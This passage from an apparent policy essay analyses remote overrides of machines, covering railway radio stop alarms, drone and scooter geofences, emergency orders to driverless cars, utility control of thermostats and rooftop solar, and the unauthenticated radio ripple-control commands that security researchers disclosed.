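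As a rough example, suppose a false alarm delays 20 trains, each carrying 200 passengers, for 15 minutes. That is 1,000 hours of delay, or $20,000 at $20 an hour. If a genuine alarm prevents a collision that would do $100 million of harm, the threshold rule favours stopping the trains even when only about one alarm in 5,000 is genuine.

Suppose a railway gets ten genuine alarms and 20 forged ones a year, and is considering a check that would reject every forgery. The check would save $400,000 a year in delays, but each genuine alarm it rejected would cost $100 million. It would therefore pay off only if it rejected fewer than one genuine alarm in 2,500. Flat batteries, wrong clocks and outdated keys in radios could easily push the rejection rate higher than that. With 1,000 forged alarms a year, the check would pay off even if it rejected one genuine alarm in 50. Leaving the signal open therefore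 makes most sense while few people misuse it, although an open signal is easy to misuse.

The calculation also counts a false stop only as a delay. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and people stuck on a stationary train sometimes climb out onto the tracks. Cybersecurity Dive points out that railways carry military supplies and that Poland is a hub for aid to Ukraine, so a delay there may help an enemy. Frequent false alarms would lead staff to expect the next one to be false.

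Passenger trains have long had an emergency brake handle that anyone on board can pull, and some people misuse it. In October 2026 a 19-year-old stopped a train near Poznań this way, according to epoznan.pl's *19-latek z podpoznańskiej miejscowości unieruchomił pociąg*. In February 2026 a man pulled the emergency brakes on a freight train carrying oil to Ukraine, which Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026) describes as an attempt to derail it. But someone who pulls a handle has to be at the train, where others may see them, and can stop only that train. A radio signal removes both limits, so the long experience with brake handles only partly justifies a radio stop that is open to anyone.

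Railways can keep the benefit of openness by stopping trains first and verifying the alarm before restarting them. Trains stop for every alarm, and the control centre then calls the sender, checks the radio's identity and has the line inspected if any doubt remains. Taiwan's railway did roughly this and was running normally after 20 minutes. Verifying before the stop would be much worse, because a train at 300 km/h covers 83 metres a second. A driver who spent ten seconds deciding whether the alarm was genuine would travel more than 800 metres further before braking.

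Under this rule, authentication still helps because it determines how quickly trains can start again, and a mistake in it delays trains by minutes rather than causing deaths. If the alarm comes from a verified radio, controllers know whom to ask about the danger. After an alarm from an unknown radio, trains can set off slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see. At 40 km/h, a train needs about 60 metres to brake to a stop.

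Stopping first does little against someone who sends the alarm again each time the trains start moving, and it does not prevent injuries from the first hard stop. Limiting the range of each alarm would help with both problems because fewer trains would brake. The alarm only has to cover the distance approaching trains need to stop, plus a margin for delays and for uncertainty about where the danger is. Even for high-speed trains, ten kilometres in each direction would usually be plenty. An alarm from a verified controller could reach further. A range limit would not have prevented the Polish incidents, in which the alarms came from several places, but it could have made each incident smaller.

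Moving the stop signal to a digital network makes such distinctions possible, but the network can fail. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reports that a fault in the digital railway radio halted trains across Germany for about two hours on the evening of 23 June 2026. Holding trains at stations is sensible when nobody can warn their drivers of danger, but this fault stopped far more trains than the reported forgeries in Poland did. A railway that replaces an open signal with an authenticated one therefore needs a backup for network failures. If that backup is the old open signal, it should work only while the network is down, or forgers will keep using it.

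None of this justifies leaving the North American link open. Only the locomotive at the other end of the same train should send commands to the rear device, so bystanders don't need access. Rejecting a genuine command could still kill people if the brake pipe were blocked, but the crew can test the link before the train leaves. The test would reveal a missing or mismatched key while the train was still in the yard, where the fault would cause a delay.

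## Geofencing of drones, scooters and driverless cars

A geofence is a boundary on a map that changes what a machine will do depending on which side of it the machine is on. It is more selective than a radio stop signal, which reaches every train within range, including trains nowhere near the danger. The hidden workshop lock on the Polish trains was a geofence. Aviation authorities want drones kept away from airports, and cities want scooters to slow down in parks.

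### How a geofence works and fails

A geofence needs a position, a map, a rule and an action. A drone's satellite receiver estimates the drone's position by measuring how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. The software checks whether that position is inside a zone on its map. If it is, the software applies the zone's rule, such as "no flying", by blocking takeoff or making the drone hover at the edge. Fortune (2015) reported that the Chinese drone maker DJI used such a system, which warned the pilot through an app and prevented the drone from entering restricted airspace.

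The vehicle's position may be wrong. In the open, an ordinary satellite receiver is usually accurate to a few metres, but among tall buildings the signals bounce off walls and the error can grow to tens of metres. The map may also be out of date. The geofence might then block a drone from flying near a stadium hours after the match has ended, or let it fly over a wildfire where firefighting aircraft have started work since the last update.

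Machines usually receive new zones over the internet, so designers have to decide what a machine should do when it loses its connection and has only its last map. Continuing to use the old map is usually better than treating everywhere as forbidden, especially for a drone that would otherwise have to land wherever it was.

An attacker can trigger or evade a geofence by broadcasting false satellite signals slightly stronger than the real ones, so that the receiver calculates whatever position the attacker has chosen. A drone over a field might land because it calculates that it is at an airport, or a drone at an airport might keep flying because it calculates that it is over a field. The attacker doesn't need access to the manufacturer's systems. Software can catch a crude forgery, such as a jump of ten kilometres in a second, by checking other sensors, but a gradual shift in position is harder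 to detect.

### Position error and buffer zones

Designers often extend the rule to a buffer, a strip just outside the zone. The buffer gives a moving machine room to stop. A drone flying at 15 m/s and braking at 3 m/s², for example, needs about 38 metres. The buffer also catches machines that are inside the zone but whose receivers place them outside. However, it also affects people who are outside the zone.

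Suppose a city wants scooters to slow down in a park, and a cycle lane runs 8 metres outside the park's edge. The scooter's position error follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, so about two thirds of readings are within *σ* of the truth. With a buffer of *b* metres, the scooter slows whenever it seems to be less than *b* metres outside the park. For a rider who is really *d* metres outside, the probability of this is

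Φ((*b* − *d*) / *σ*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a rider inside the park, *d* is negative.

| Position error (*σ*) | Buffer | Riders in the cycle lane wrongly slowed | Riders 2 m inside the park missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | None | 5% | 34% |
| 5 m | 10 m | 66% | 1% |
| 2 m | 4 m | 2% | 0.1% |

With a 5-metre positioning error, a city can set a geofence to avoid restricting riders in a cycle lane or to restrict all riders in the park beside it, but not both. More accurate positioning reduces both kinds of error.

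These percentages are for a single reading. If a scooter took 20 independent readings along the lane, even the 5% error rate would slow about two thirds of riders at least once. The software could wait until several readings in a row agree, but reflections from a building can distort them all in the same way, and waiting delays the response to riders who really are in the park.

Under the threshold rule, a wide buffer makes sense around a runway, where a collision could kill hundreds of people and a false activation wastes a photographer's afternoon. It makes much less sense beside a cycle lane. In both places, the buffer burdens people who live, work or travel just outside the boundary.

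### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced its geofence in 2013 as a voluntary feature, when there were few rules for small drones. It covered airports, power plants and government buildings, and could also recognise temporary restrictions around wildfires, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*.

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its own map of the United States with data from the FAA and stopped enforcing the no-fly zones. Pilots now get a warning they can dismiss. DJI (2025) argued that aviation authorities had since drawn official maps, and that Remote ID, a system by which drones broadcast their identity, made offenders much easier to detect. It also cited the principle that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

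Critics thought this reckless. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* objected that DJI had made it easier to fly illegally at airports, at military bases and over the White House. Shortly before the change, a DJI drone had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, and The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited the collision as a reason to doubt that all pilots can follow the rules.

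But the collision happened on 9 January, four days before the change, so the change can't have caused it. If anything, the collision is evidence against the old system, which was supposed to recognise wildfire restrictions.

DJI replaced its own map with the FAA's and, at the same time, stopped making its drones enforce the map's restrictions. The change of map is easy to defend, because a private map could ground a pilot whom the FAA had authorised to fly, and the pilot could then appeal only to the company.

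Ending enforcement is harder to defend. A warning is enough for a pilot who didn't know about the zone, and a lock won't stop someone willing to modify the drone or buy another brand. The lock matters for pilots who would see the warning and fly anyway. They endanger people in other aircraft, who haven't agreed to the risk, and Remote ID mostly helps find such pilots afterwards.

It would probably be better for a public authority to draw the map and for the law to require every manufacturer to keep its drones out of the zones where flying is most dangerous, such as the approaches to runways. Drones would need to unlock for pilots with permission, including the police and fire services. Officials could misuse a mandatory lock by declaring a temporary zone to keep journalists' drones away from a protest, so each zone would need a published reason and an end date.

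As of late 2026, DJI does not appear to have restored the locks in the United States, and no one seems to have published figures on whether more pilots now enter restricted airspace. Users had to go online and click "Update" for the switch to take effect, so two identical drones in the same field may have followed different rules for a while.

### Scooters and city speed zones

Both cities and rental companies draw scooter zones. Austin Monitor (2019) reported that Austin worked with the companies to slow scooters in restricted areas of its parks, and that riders got an alert before entering an area where scooters were not allowed. The rental company Bird drew some zones of its own, starting around schools, and capped the speed there at 8 mph. According to SlashGear, Bird's app showed the zones on a map and told riders why the scooter had slowed.

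CarSifu's *Did your rented e-scooter suddenly shut down?* describes how scooters from three companies behaved differently at the border between Los Angeles and Beverly Hills. A Jump scooter slowed from 15 mph to 5 mph, and a Bird stopped completely. A Lime continued at 15 mph but would not let the rider end the trip in Beverly Hills. The director of a local cycling group complained that there were no signs telling riders about these restrictions.

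Most of the evidence about scooters that slow without warning comes from complaints like that one. The slowing is dangerous because the driver of a car behind doesn't expect a scooter to stop at an invisible line. The danger is easy to reduce. A scooter that slows from 15 to 5 mph over five seconds travels about 22 metres, so it could beep and start slowing that far before the border.

Researchers know more about compliance, although the best studies cover bans and citywide speed caps rather than local slow zones. Atlanta used a geofence to disable rental scooters at night, and Planetizen's *Banning Electric Scooters Results in More, Longer Car Trips, Study Says* (2022) quotes the finding of "near perfect compliance". But travel times rose by 9–11% for daily commuting and by 37% for large events, probably because some people drove instead.

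Low speed caps can also encourage e-scooter riders to use the pavement. Cicchino, Chaudhary and Solomon (2024), in *How are e-scooter speed limiter settings associated with user behavior?*, observed 2,004 riders in Washington, where the cap was 10 mph, and Austin, where it was 20 mph. On streets without bike lanes, Washington riders were 51% more likely than Austin riders to ride on the pavement. In central Washington, two thirds of riders on these streets used the pavement despite a ban, according to IIHS's *Low caps on e-scooter speeds encourage sidewalk riding*.

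The cap may not explain the whole gap, because the two cities differ in many ways. Still, it makes sense that people on slow scooters would rather not share a lane with cars. The scooters obey the speed limit perfectly, but their riders move onto the pavements, among pedestrians. A second geofence around the pavements would not solve this, because a pavement is often narrower than the error in a scooter's measured position.

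### Emergency orders to driverless cars

A driverless car normally works inside a geofence, because its permit specifies where it may drive. Regulators can shrink that area. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

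Since 1 July 2026, California law has let emergency officials respond to events such as a fire or a shooting by sending a company an "emergency geofencing message", which orders its driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. According to the statute on FindLaw, these officials include, but are not limited to, dispatchers, police and other first responders. The message can identify the area by an address, an intersection or coordinates, and it must state how long the order lasts. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply.

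The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so some cars may reach the scene before they receive the instruction.

The statute is weaker on verification. Officials may use any "commonly available communication methods", which could presumably include a phone call or an email. An agency that wants to send messages must first notify the company, which has 30 business days to provide the information the agency needs. The agency and the company could use that time to agree on passwords or a call-back number. But neither the statute nor the testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* appears to require a check on who sent a message. The statute also does not limit the size or duration of a zone, so a convincing forged message could clear a whole district of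 robotaxis.

When told to avoid a few streets for ten minutes, the companies could obey first and verify the order immediately afterwards, as a railway can with a radio alarm, because a mistake would do little harm. But they should call the dispatch centre before obeying an order to leave half the city.

The California DMV's first draft kept each zone in force until the requesting agency cleared it. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected that this contradicted the statute and would burden dispatchers. The DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, so zones now expire unless an official extends them. Automatic expiry works better when a busy dispatcher forgets about a zone, but cars may return too early if the emergency runs long.

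The testing rules provide little for passengers. The company must be able to talk to them, and it must explain to first responders how to tell whether anyone is on board and how to help them out. The geofencing rules do not cover what happens to a passenger's trip. A passenger whose destination is inside the zone will probably have to get out at the edge, and has no counter-override.

People already inside the zone could be worse off. Someone trying to escape a wildfire may call a robotaxi, and the statute makes no exception for cars coming to collect people. An official could use the company's emergency phone line to direct individual cars in, but this depends on someone thinking to do it.

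A company that ignores an order risks permit restrictions or a suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Moon (2026) reported in October, in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, that California had also decided to penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

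### Driverless cars in the way of first responders

Such orders might have helped San Francisco's firefighters when they arrived at an overturned car near a freeway ramp and found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped close by. They could not tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. SFMTA (2025) described the incident in a second letter, in December, which criticised the DMV for dropping a proposal to make a car's status visible from outside. The city had also waited up to 90 minutes for companies to deal with stuck cars.

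A driverless car can't follow an order to leave if it can't move. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that several Waymo cars needed towing after San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 because, according to the company, their batteries had died in heavy traffic.

Four days after the holiday, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency told them to focus on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month.

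The letter is a "call to action" and not a binding order, although NHTSA mentioned its enforcement powers. The letter doesn't identify any incidents or companies (Carrier Management, 2026), so outsiders can't judge how common the problem is or whether it has improved since.

NHTSA wants driverless cars to recognise emergency scenes themselves, while California's orders rely on someone outside the car to alert it. Both are worth having, because nobody may have time to send a message in the first minutes of an emergency, and a car may not recognise what is in front of it in thick smoke.

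### Cars without a brake pedal

On 25 June 2026, two weeks before the letter, NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, and cars with manual controls would keep the pedal. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists the change as a proposal, although the headline of Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) makes it sound final.

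The proposal would remove a physical control that people could use to counter the car's override. Passengers would lose little, since someone in the back seat can't reach a pedal, and a frightened passenger who could reach one might stop the car in fast traffic.

First responders would lose more. If a stuck car has human controls, police and firefighters in San Francisco sometimes move it themselves, with help from the company's remote staff. Without those controls, they would depend on the remote staff and a working connection, or on a tow truck. California law gives them access to a car's manual override only if the car has one. The state may also be unable to require a substitute, because some of its design rules may already conflict with federal authority over vehicle design, according to Inside Global Tech.

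NHTSA could solve much of this by requiring a switch on the outside of the car that holds it still and works without a network connection. Firefighters could have used one on each of the cars beside the overturned vehicle. The switch would need a lock so that passers-by couldn't strand passengers, and the fire service would need a key that fits every company's cars.

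## Grid operators that turn down household devices

An electricity company can turn down the air conditioning in tens of thousands of homes with a single signal. This is a form of demand response, which means reducing or shifting electricity use when the grid is short of power or overloaded.

### Why a grid may need help within minutes

Power stations have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as people are using, because the grid stores hardly any. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down under the extra load, and the frequency of the alternating current falls. In Europe, the frequency is normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz).

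*BlinkenCity* (2025), a study of radio-controlled switches by the security firm Positive Security, describes what happens as a grid's frequency falls. Below 49.8 Hz, operators call on reserves and disconnect factories that have agreed to it. At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off other customers in stages. At 47.5 Hz, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and engineers have to restart the grid from a complete shutdown.

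Batteries and power stations that are already running can cover a sudden loss of supply at first, but a cold power station may take hours to start. Air conditioners can switch off within minutes. If too few do, the operator may have to cut power to whole neighbourhoods, including their fridges, lifts and home medical equipment.

Demand response also helps with local overloads. A street's transformer can overheat when many residents charge their cars after work, even if the country has plenty of power. Some grids have the opposite problem, when rooftop solar panels produce more than people can use.

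### A demand response event

On the day before a heatwave, a utility forecasts that it will be short of power between 4 p.m. and 7 p.m. the next day. It warns the customers in its programme, and when the shortage begins it sends a signal over the internet that raises the target temperature on their thermostats by a few degrees. Residents who get too hot can usually opt out by changing the setting back, which is a counter-override. At 7 p.m. the thermostats return to their normal settings.

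Some utilities pay customers a flat fee for taking part. Others pay for the electricity saved. According to a brief from the Colorado General Assembly, some organisations have had to pay the market price for these savings since 2011. Whoever pays for savings must estimate how much electricity each customer would otherwise have used, typically from the customer's use on similar days. A customer can inflate this estimate by running the air conditioner harder on those days.

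### What 20,000 air conditioners can save

Suppose 20,000 homes each have an air conditioner that draws 3 kW and has to run 60% of the time to keep the home at 24°C. Together, the air conditioners use 36 MW on average. If 10% of the thermostats miss the signal and 15% of the remaining customers opt out, 15,300 homes respond, and their air conditioners normally use 27.5 MW.

The utility raises their target to 27°C, and all their air conditioners stop. Suppose that a home without cooling would eventually reach 38°C, and that its temperature after *t* hours is

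38 − 14*e*<sup>−*t*/6</sup>

The indoor temperature reaches 27°C after about an hour and a half. The air conditioners then start again, though they run less than before because a warmer home takes in less heat.

| | Power the 15,300 homes use |
|---|---|
| Before the event | 27.5 MW |
| First hour and a half | None |
| Rest of the event | 21.6 MW |
| Just after the event | 45.9 MW |

The saving therefore shrinks from 27.5 MW to about 6 MW, unless the utility lets the homes get even hotter. When the event ends, every air conditioner runs without a break to bring its home back to 24°C. For over an hour and a half, the homes use 18 MW more than they would have without the event. If the grid is still short of power, the surge could cause a second emergency.

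The utility can avoid most of this by releasing the homes in small groups. Spreading the release over three hours and 20 minutes would halve the surge, to about 9 MW, although the last homes would stay warm much longer than the first.

### Three bargains

Programmes in Colorado, Germany and Australia offer households very different terms.

| | Xcel Energy, Colorado | Germany, section 14a | Australia, solar shut-off |
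|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Power shortage | Overloaded local network | Too much solar power |
| Devices | Air conditioners | Heat pumps, car chargers, cooling systems and batteries | Rooftop solar panels |
| Basis | Voluntary contract | Law | State rules |
| What the household keeps | Some cooling | At least 4.2 kW per device | In some states, the solar power it uses itself |
| Can the user cancel? | Usually, but not in an emergency | No | No |
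| What the household gets | $100, then $25 a year | Lower network fees | In South Australia, permission to export more |

### Colorado's locked thermostats

On 30 August 2022, a power plant outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. Xcel Energy declared an "energy emergency", and about 22,000 customers could not change their thermostats for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico, who was trying to cool his partner's home, found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

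The 22,000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers who lost control of their thermostats had all joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards. The programme had about 45,600 members, according to KNSI's *22,000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022). Members could override thermostat changes during ordinary events but not during emergencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said customers had chosen to give up some control in exchange for the incentives, and that a short period of discomfort helped everybody.

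Xcel had a much better claim to consent than most of the lenders who disable cars, because nobody needed the programme to get electricity. Its disclosure worked less well, because this was the first lockout in six years and customers were used to being able to override the thermostat. Talarico told Denver7 he'd had no idea it could lock. The thermostat did display the real reason for the lockout, unlike the Polish trains, which falsely reported a broken compressor.

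The lockout was probably proportionate for most homes. If these air conditioners resembled those in the example, stopping them reduced demand by about 40 MW at first. Xcel would have had to black out 10,000 homes using 4 kW each to get the same reduction, and those homes would have lost all their power, including cooling.

A thermostat lock needs exceptions, since 88°F indoors can be dangerous for a baby or a frail person. Letting one home in 50 cancel for medical reasons would reduce the power saved by less than 1 MW. The thermostat could also resume cooling whenever the home reaches a set limit, such as 82°F. It measures the temperature itself, so this safeguard would work even without a connection.

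Xcel does not appear to have announced any change to the emergency lock since then. In August 2025, during another hot spell and an unrelated plant outage, it issued an alert urging customers to use less electricity, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Such an appeal leaves the decision with customers, but the company cannot know in advance how much power they will save.

### Germany's guaranteed minimum

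Section 14a of Germany's energy law deals with overloaded local networks. It covers new heat pumps, private car chargers, cooling systems and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kW, according to Ohra Energie's *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen*, a utility's customer leaflet. The Bundesnetzagentur (2023), the federal network regulator, set the current rules in a decision that took effect in January 2024. VDE's *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung*, a paper from an engineering association, specifies that only the local network operator may order a reduction, and only temporarily, when the local network is in a critical state.

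Owners of these devices cannot opt out of being turned down, but they get more in return than Xcel's customers. The operator may not refuse or delay a connection because the local network might overload, and it must leave each device at least 4.2 kW. The household also pays lower network fees. One option is a flat reduction of roughly €110 to €190 a year, depending on the region. The German research group Fraunhofer CINES (2025) explains that since April 2025 households can also choose fees that vary with the time of day.

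Suppose a 400 kW transformer serves 100 homes. In the evening, the homes use 1 kW each and 40 cars charge at 11 kW each, for a total of 540 kW. Limiting each charger to 4.2 kW reduces the total to 268 kW, though a limit of 7.5 kW would reduce it to the transformer's capacity of 400 kW. Even at 4.2 kW, eight hours of charging gives a car roughly 170 km of range, so most drivers would not notice the limit by morning.

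The rules are stricter when operators have weaker evidence of an overload. An operator that measures an overload can limit devices until the overload ends. Until the end of 2028, operators that cannot yet measure local loads may act on a forecast instead, but for no more than two hours a day. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2022) objected that the regulator's draft set no daily limit for reductions based on measurements. The lack of a limit matters less for cars, which can charge slowly all night on the guaranteed minimum, than for a large heat pump in a badly insulated house.

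Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025), a municipal utility, tells customers that turning down their devices is a temporary measure until the network has been expanded, which is expensive and delayed by a shortage of skilled workers. An operator that can turn down customers' devices has less reason to expand the network quickly. Operators must document their interventions and publish them on a shared website, which should show whether the same streets are limited year after year.

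Few operators can have used the power widely by late 2026, because many homes still lack the equipment. Fraunhofer CINES found that the many different data formats and interfaces often prevent simple installation and reliable communication. *Den Steuerungsrollout jetzt konsistent regeln* (2026), a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that contradictory requirements in three laws slow the rollout and raise its cost.

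### Australia's solar shut-off

On a mild, sunny day, rooftop solar panels can produce nearly all the electricity an Australian state uses. *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* (Vorrath and Hannam, 2026) reports that rooftop solar provided 99.9% of one state's supply, and that grid demand in one state fell to 2 MW. This is a problem because the grid still relies on large generators for stability, and these cannot run below a certain output.

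*Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026), a consultation paper from AEMC, the commission that makes Australia's electricity rules, describes three alert levels for low demand. At the third level, demand is too low for the grid to operate securely. The market operator, AEMO, can then direct power stations and large batteries, or tell network companies to raise demand, for example by switching on water heaters. As a last resort, the network companies shut off rooftop solar.

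New South Wales adopted an emergency backstop after Western Australia, South Australia, Queensland and Victoria, according to the NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism*. The state's network companies may use it only on AEMO's instruction. Endeavour Energy, one of those companies, says the requirements for new systems are being phased in from November 2026.

Householders objected when AEMO first asked for this power. Renew Economy's *Why AEMO wants the power to cut off your rooftop solar* reports that AEMO promised to use it only as a last resort and in "exceedingly rare" circumstances. So far it has kept that promise. AEMO's *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)* lists eight days of emergency use in the national market, all in South Australia:

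| Date | Cause | Solar power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2021 | Demand too low | About 70 MW |
| 13–17 and 19 November 2022 | A storm had cut the state off from the national grid | Up to about 410 MW, for four to nine hours a day |
| 15 February 2024 | Damaged power lines had left the state at risk of being cut off | 51 MW |

The mechanism is much less reliable than a switch. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) estimates that, a few years after a scheme starts, installers have set up 70–80% of the required devices correctly. Of those, 70–85% respond to the signal. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response of about 50–68%, so an operator that needs to cut 300 MW has to send the order to between 440 and 600 MW of panels. Some manufacturers' servers also passed the command on hours late, and some devices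 took up to six hours to respond, although AEMO wants a response within about 60 minutes.

In February 2024, South Australia's newer system for small installations covered panels that were producing 11.1 MW. AEMO broke down what happened to it:

| | MW |
|---|---|
| Switched off as ordered | 4.1 |
| Reduced automatically after losing their connection | 0.8 |
| Used by the households themselves, as the rules allow | 2.2 |
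| Not yet shown to be set up correctly | 2.0 |
| Set up correctly but did not respond | 0.8 |
| Breaking a fixed export limit | 1.0 |
| Within a fixed export limit | 0.1 |

Households whose panels were set up properly bore the whole cut, while those that broke the rules kept exporting. Each household probably lost little, since six hours of exporting 4 kW at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour is worth A$1.20. The unfairness would matter more if shut-offs became common.

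South Australia's newer system restricts users less than most remote overrides do. An order stops exports to the grid but still lets the household use its own solar power. If the panels lose their internet connection, they can still export up to 1.5 kW. Customers who don't want remote control can choose a permanent export limit of 1.5 kW per phase.

If the shut-off fails, the remaining measures affect households more. A network company can raise the voltage until solar equipment disconnects itself. This needs no link to the home, but it can harm appliances if used often. According to AEMO, raising the voltage provided at least two thirds of the cut in November 2022. The only option after that is to disconnect whole neighbourhoods that are exporting power, which leaves every home in them without electricity.

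Regular tests reveal such weaknesses before an emergency. South Australia scheduled its annual test for 25 August 2026 (Heynes, 2026, *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia*). Tests also show which panels fail to restart, a fault that households might otherwise discover only from their next bill.

It is uncertain whether shut-offs will stay rare. AEMC cites projections ranging from zero to 135 days a year at the third alert level, with the highest figure for South Australia by 2031. Most of those days might not require a shut-off, because other measures come first. AEMO (2026) expects new batteries, electric cars, data centres and a government offer of free midday electricity to improve the outlook, but it still wants the shut-off available for unusual conditions.

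The alert levels are AEMO's own procedure, and the national electricity rules do not yet define them. A panel of the commission has proposed adding them to the rules. AEMO opposes this for now, arguing that its duty to keep the grid secure already gives it the authority and that it needs to keep adapting the procedure. The need to adapt is a fair reason not to fix technical thresholds in law, but it does not apply to the promise of last-resort use, which the rules could include without specifying any numbers.

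### Radio ripple control

A grid operator also needs a way to send commands to the devices. About a century ago, electricity companies began using ripple control, in which they send tones along their power lines and receivers switch equipment on or off when they detect the right tone. A later version sends the commands by long-wave radio. The company EFR runs three transmitters that serve receivers in Germany, Austria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia.

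Around 300 customers, mostly energy companies, use EFR's network to control street lamps, heat pumps, car chargers, and solar and wind plants. The latest figure Positive Security found was more than 1.6 million receivers.

In December 2024, the researchers Fabian Bräunlein and Luca Melette announced at a hacker conference in Hamburg that EFR's commands were neither encrypted nor authenticated. Receivers could not distinguish them from commands sent by someone else, a weakness shared by the Polish trains that stop for anyone who transmits the right signal. The researchers demonstrated the flaw in EFR's system by switching off a solar installation.

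According to Positive Security, university researchers had identified the weakness by 2013, and EFR had developed an encrypted version by 2015, but no customer would pay for it. This is unsurprising, because an energy company would have had to pay for new receivers, while a blackout would mostly have harmed other people.

The researchers say EFR cooperated at first and advised customers not to use the receivers for very large power plants. Its lawyers later warned the researchers against presenting their findings. Hours before the talk, EFR publicly denied that the attack scenario was possible. The researchers say an earlier letter from EFR's lawyers had accepted that it was possible with many large transmitting stations.

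Such an attack might be able to cause a blackout across Europe. Bräunlein and Melette estimated that radio ripple control covers up to 60 GW of generation and demand in Germany. This figure is rough, and neither EFR nor the regulator had one of its own, but even a much smaller amount could disturb the European grid. In 2021, an unexpected loss of about 3 GW in Poland, a twentieth of the estimate, lowered Europe's frequency by 0.16 Hz.

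The dispute is therefore about how many receivers an attacker could control at once. The researchers considered this the hardest part and thought it would take a state-backed group. Albert Moser, a professor at RWTH Aachen University, told Der Spiegel that an attack of this magnitude could cause the first Europe-wide power cut. His assessment supports their view of the consequences, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out such an attack. A regional power cut would require much less and seems the more realistic danger.

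The planned replacement for the old radio receivers is a smart meter with a communication gateway, which uses certificates to check who sent a command. Germany began the rollout in January 2025 and expected it to take about seven years, with the largest power plants not starting until 2028. The researchers suggested starting with those plants because a few hundred plants account for much of the risk. The rollout has been delayed, so the old receivers probably still control many devices in late 2026.

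### Inverters and their manufacturers

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. Most new inverters connect to a manufacturer's server, which collects performance data and sends software updates. S&P Global estimates that more than 80% of the solar inverters in Europe come from Chinese suppliers.

Manufacturers can control inverters remotely. Every internet-based shut-off scheme in Australia so far depends on the servers or software of manufacturers and other technology companies, according to AEMO. Christoph Podewils, who heads an association of European solar manufacturers, told DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". The association's members compete with Chinese suppliers, but his claim presumably covers their own inverters too.

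There is much less evidence of misuse. In the clearest reported case, some inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working in the United States in November 2024 and displayed a message that they were not approved for use there. Deye was in a commercial dispute with its American partner, Sol-Ark. Accounts differ on whether someone sent an order or an automatic check disabled the inverters. Either way, the owners lost the use of equipment they had paid for because of that dispute, not because of an attack on a grid.

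Other claims remain suspicions. In *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025), a question to the European Commission, Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament, cites reports of undisclosed communication devices in Chinese inverters. Such a device could bypass a firewall, but finding one would not prove that anyone had used it or meant to. Groothuis also argues that six Chinese companies, with 219 GW of inverters in Europe, could shut down the grid, because Spain's grid collapsed after losing 2.2 GW. This comparison is too simple, because uncontrolled voltage played a major part in the Spanish blackout, but losing even a small share of the 219 GW at once would still be dangerous.

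In May 2026 the European Union confirmed a ban on EU funding for projects that use inverters from countries it considers high-risk, including China. Abnett, Twidale and Chestney report in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* that the ban could affect more than a fifth of new solar capacity. The ban leaves existing inverters in place. pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) argues that even replacing all of them would do little to remove the risk, because data loggers, cameras and other connected equipment at solar plants can also give attackers access.

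Lithuania has instead banned remote Chinese access to the management systems of solar, wind and storage facilities, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). The ban directly targets the connection used to send commands and lets owners keep their equipment. As with the Oslo buses, owners then need another way to install security fixes.

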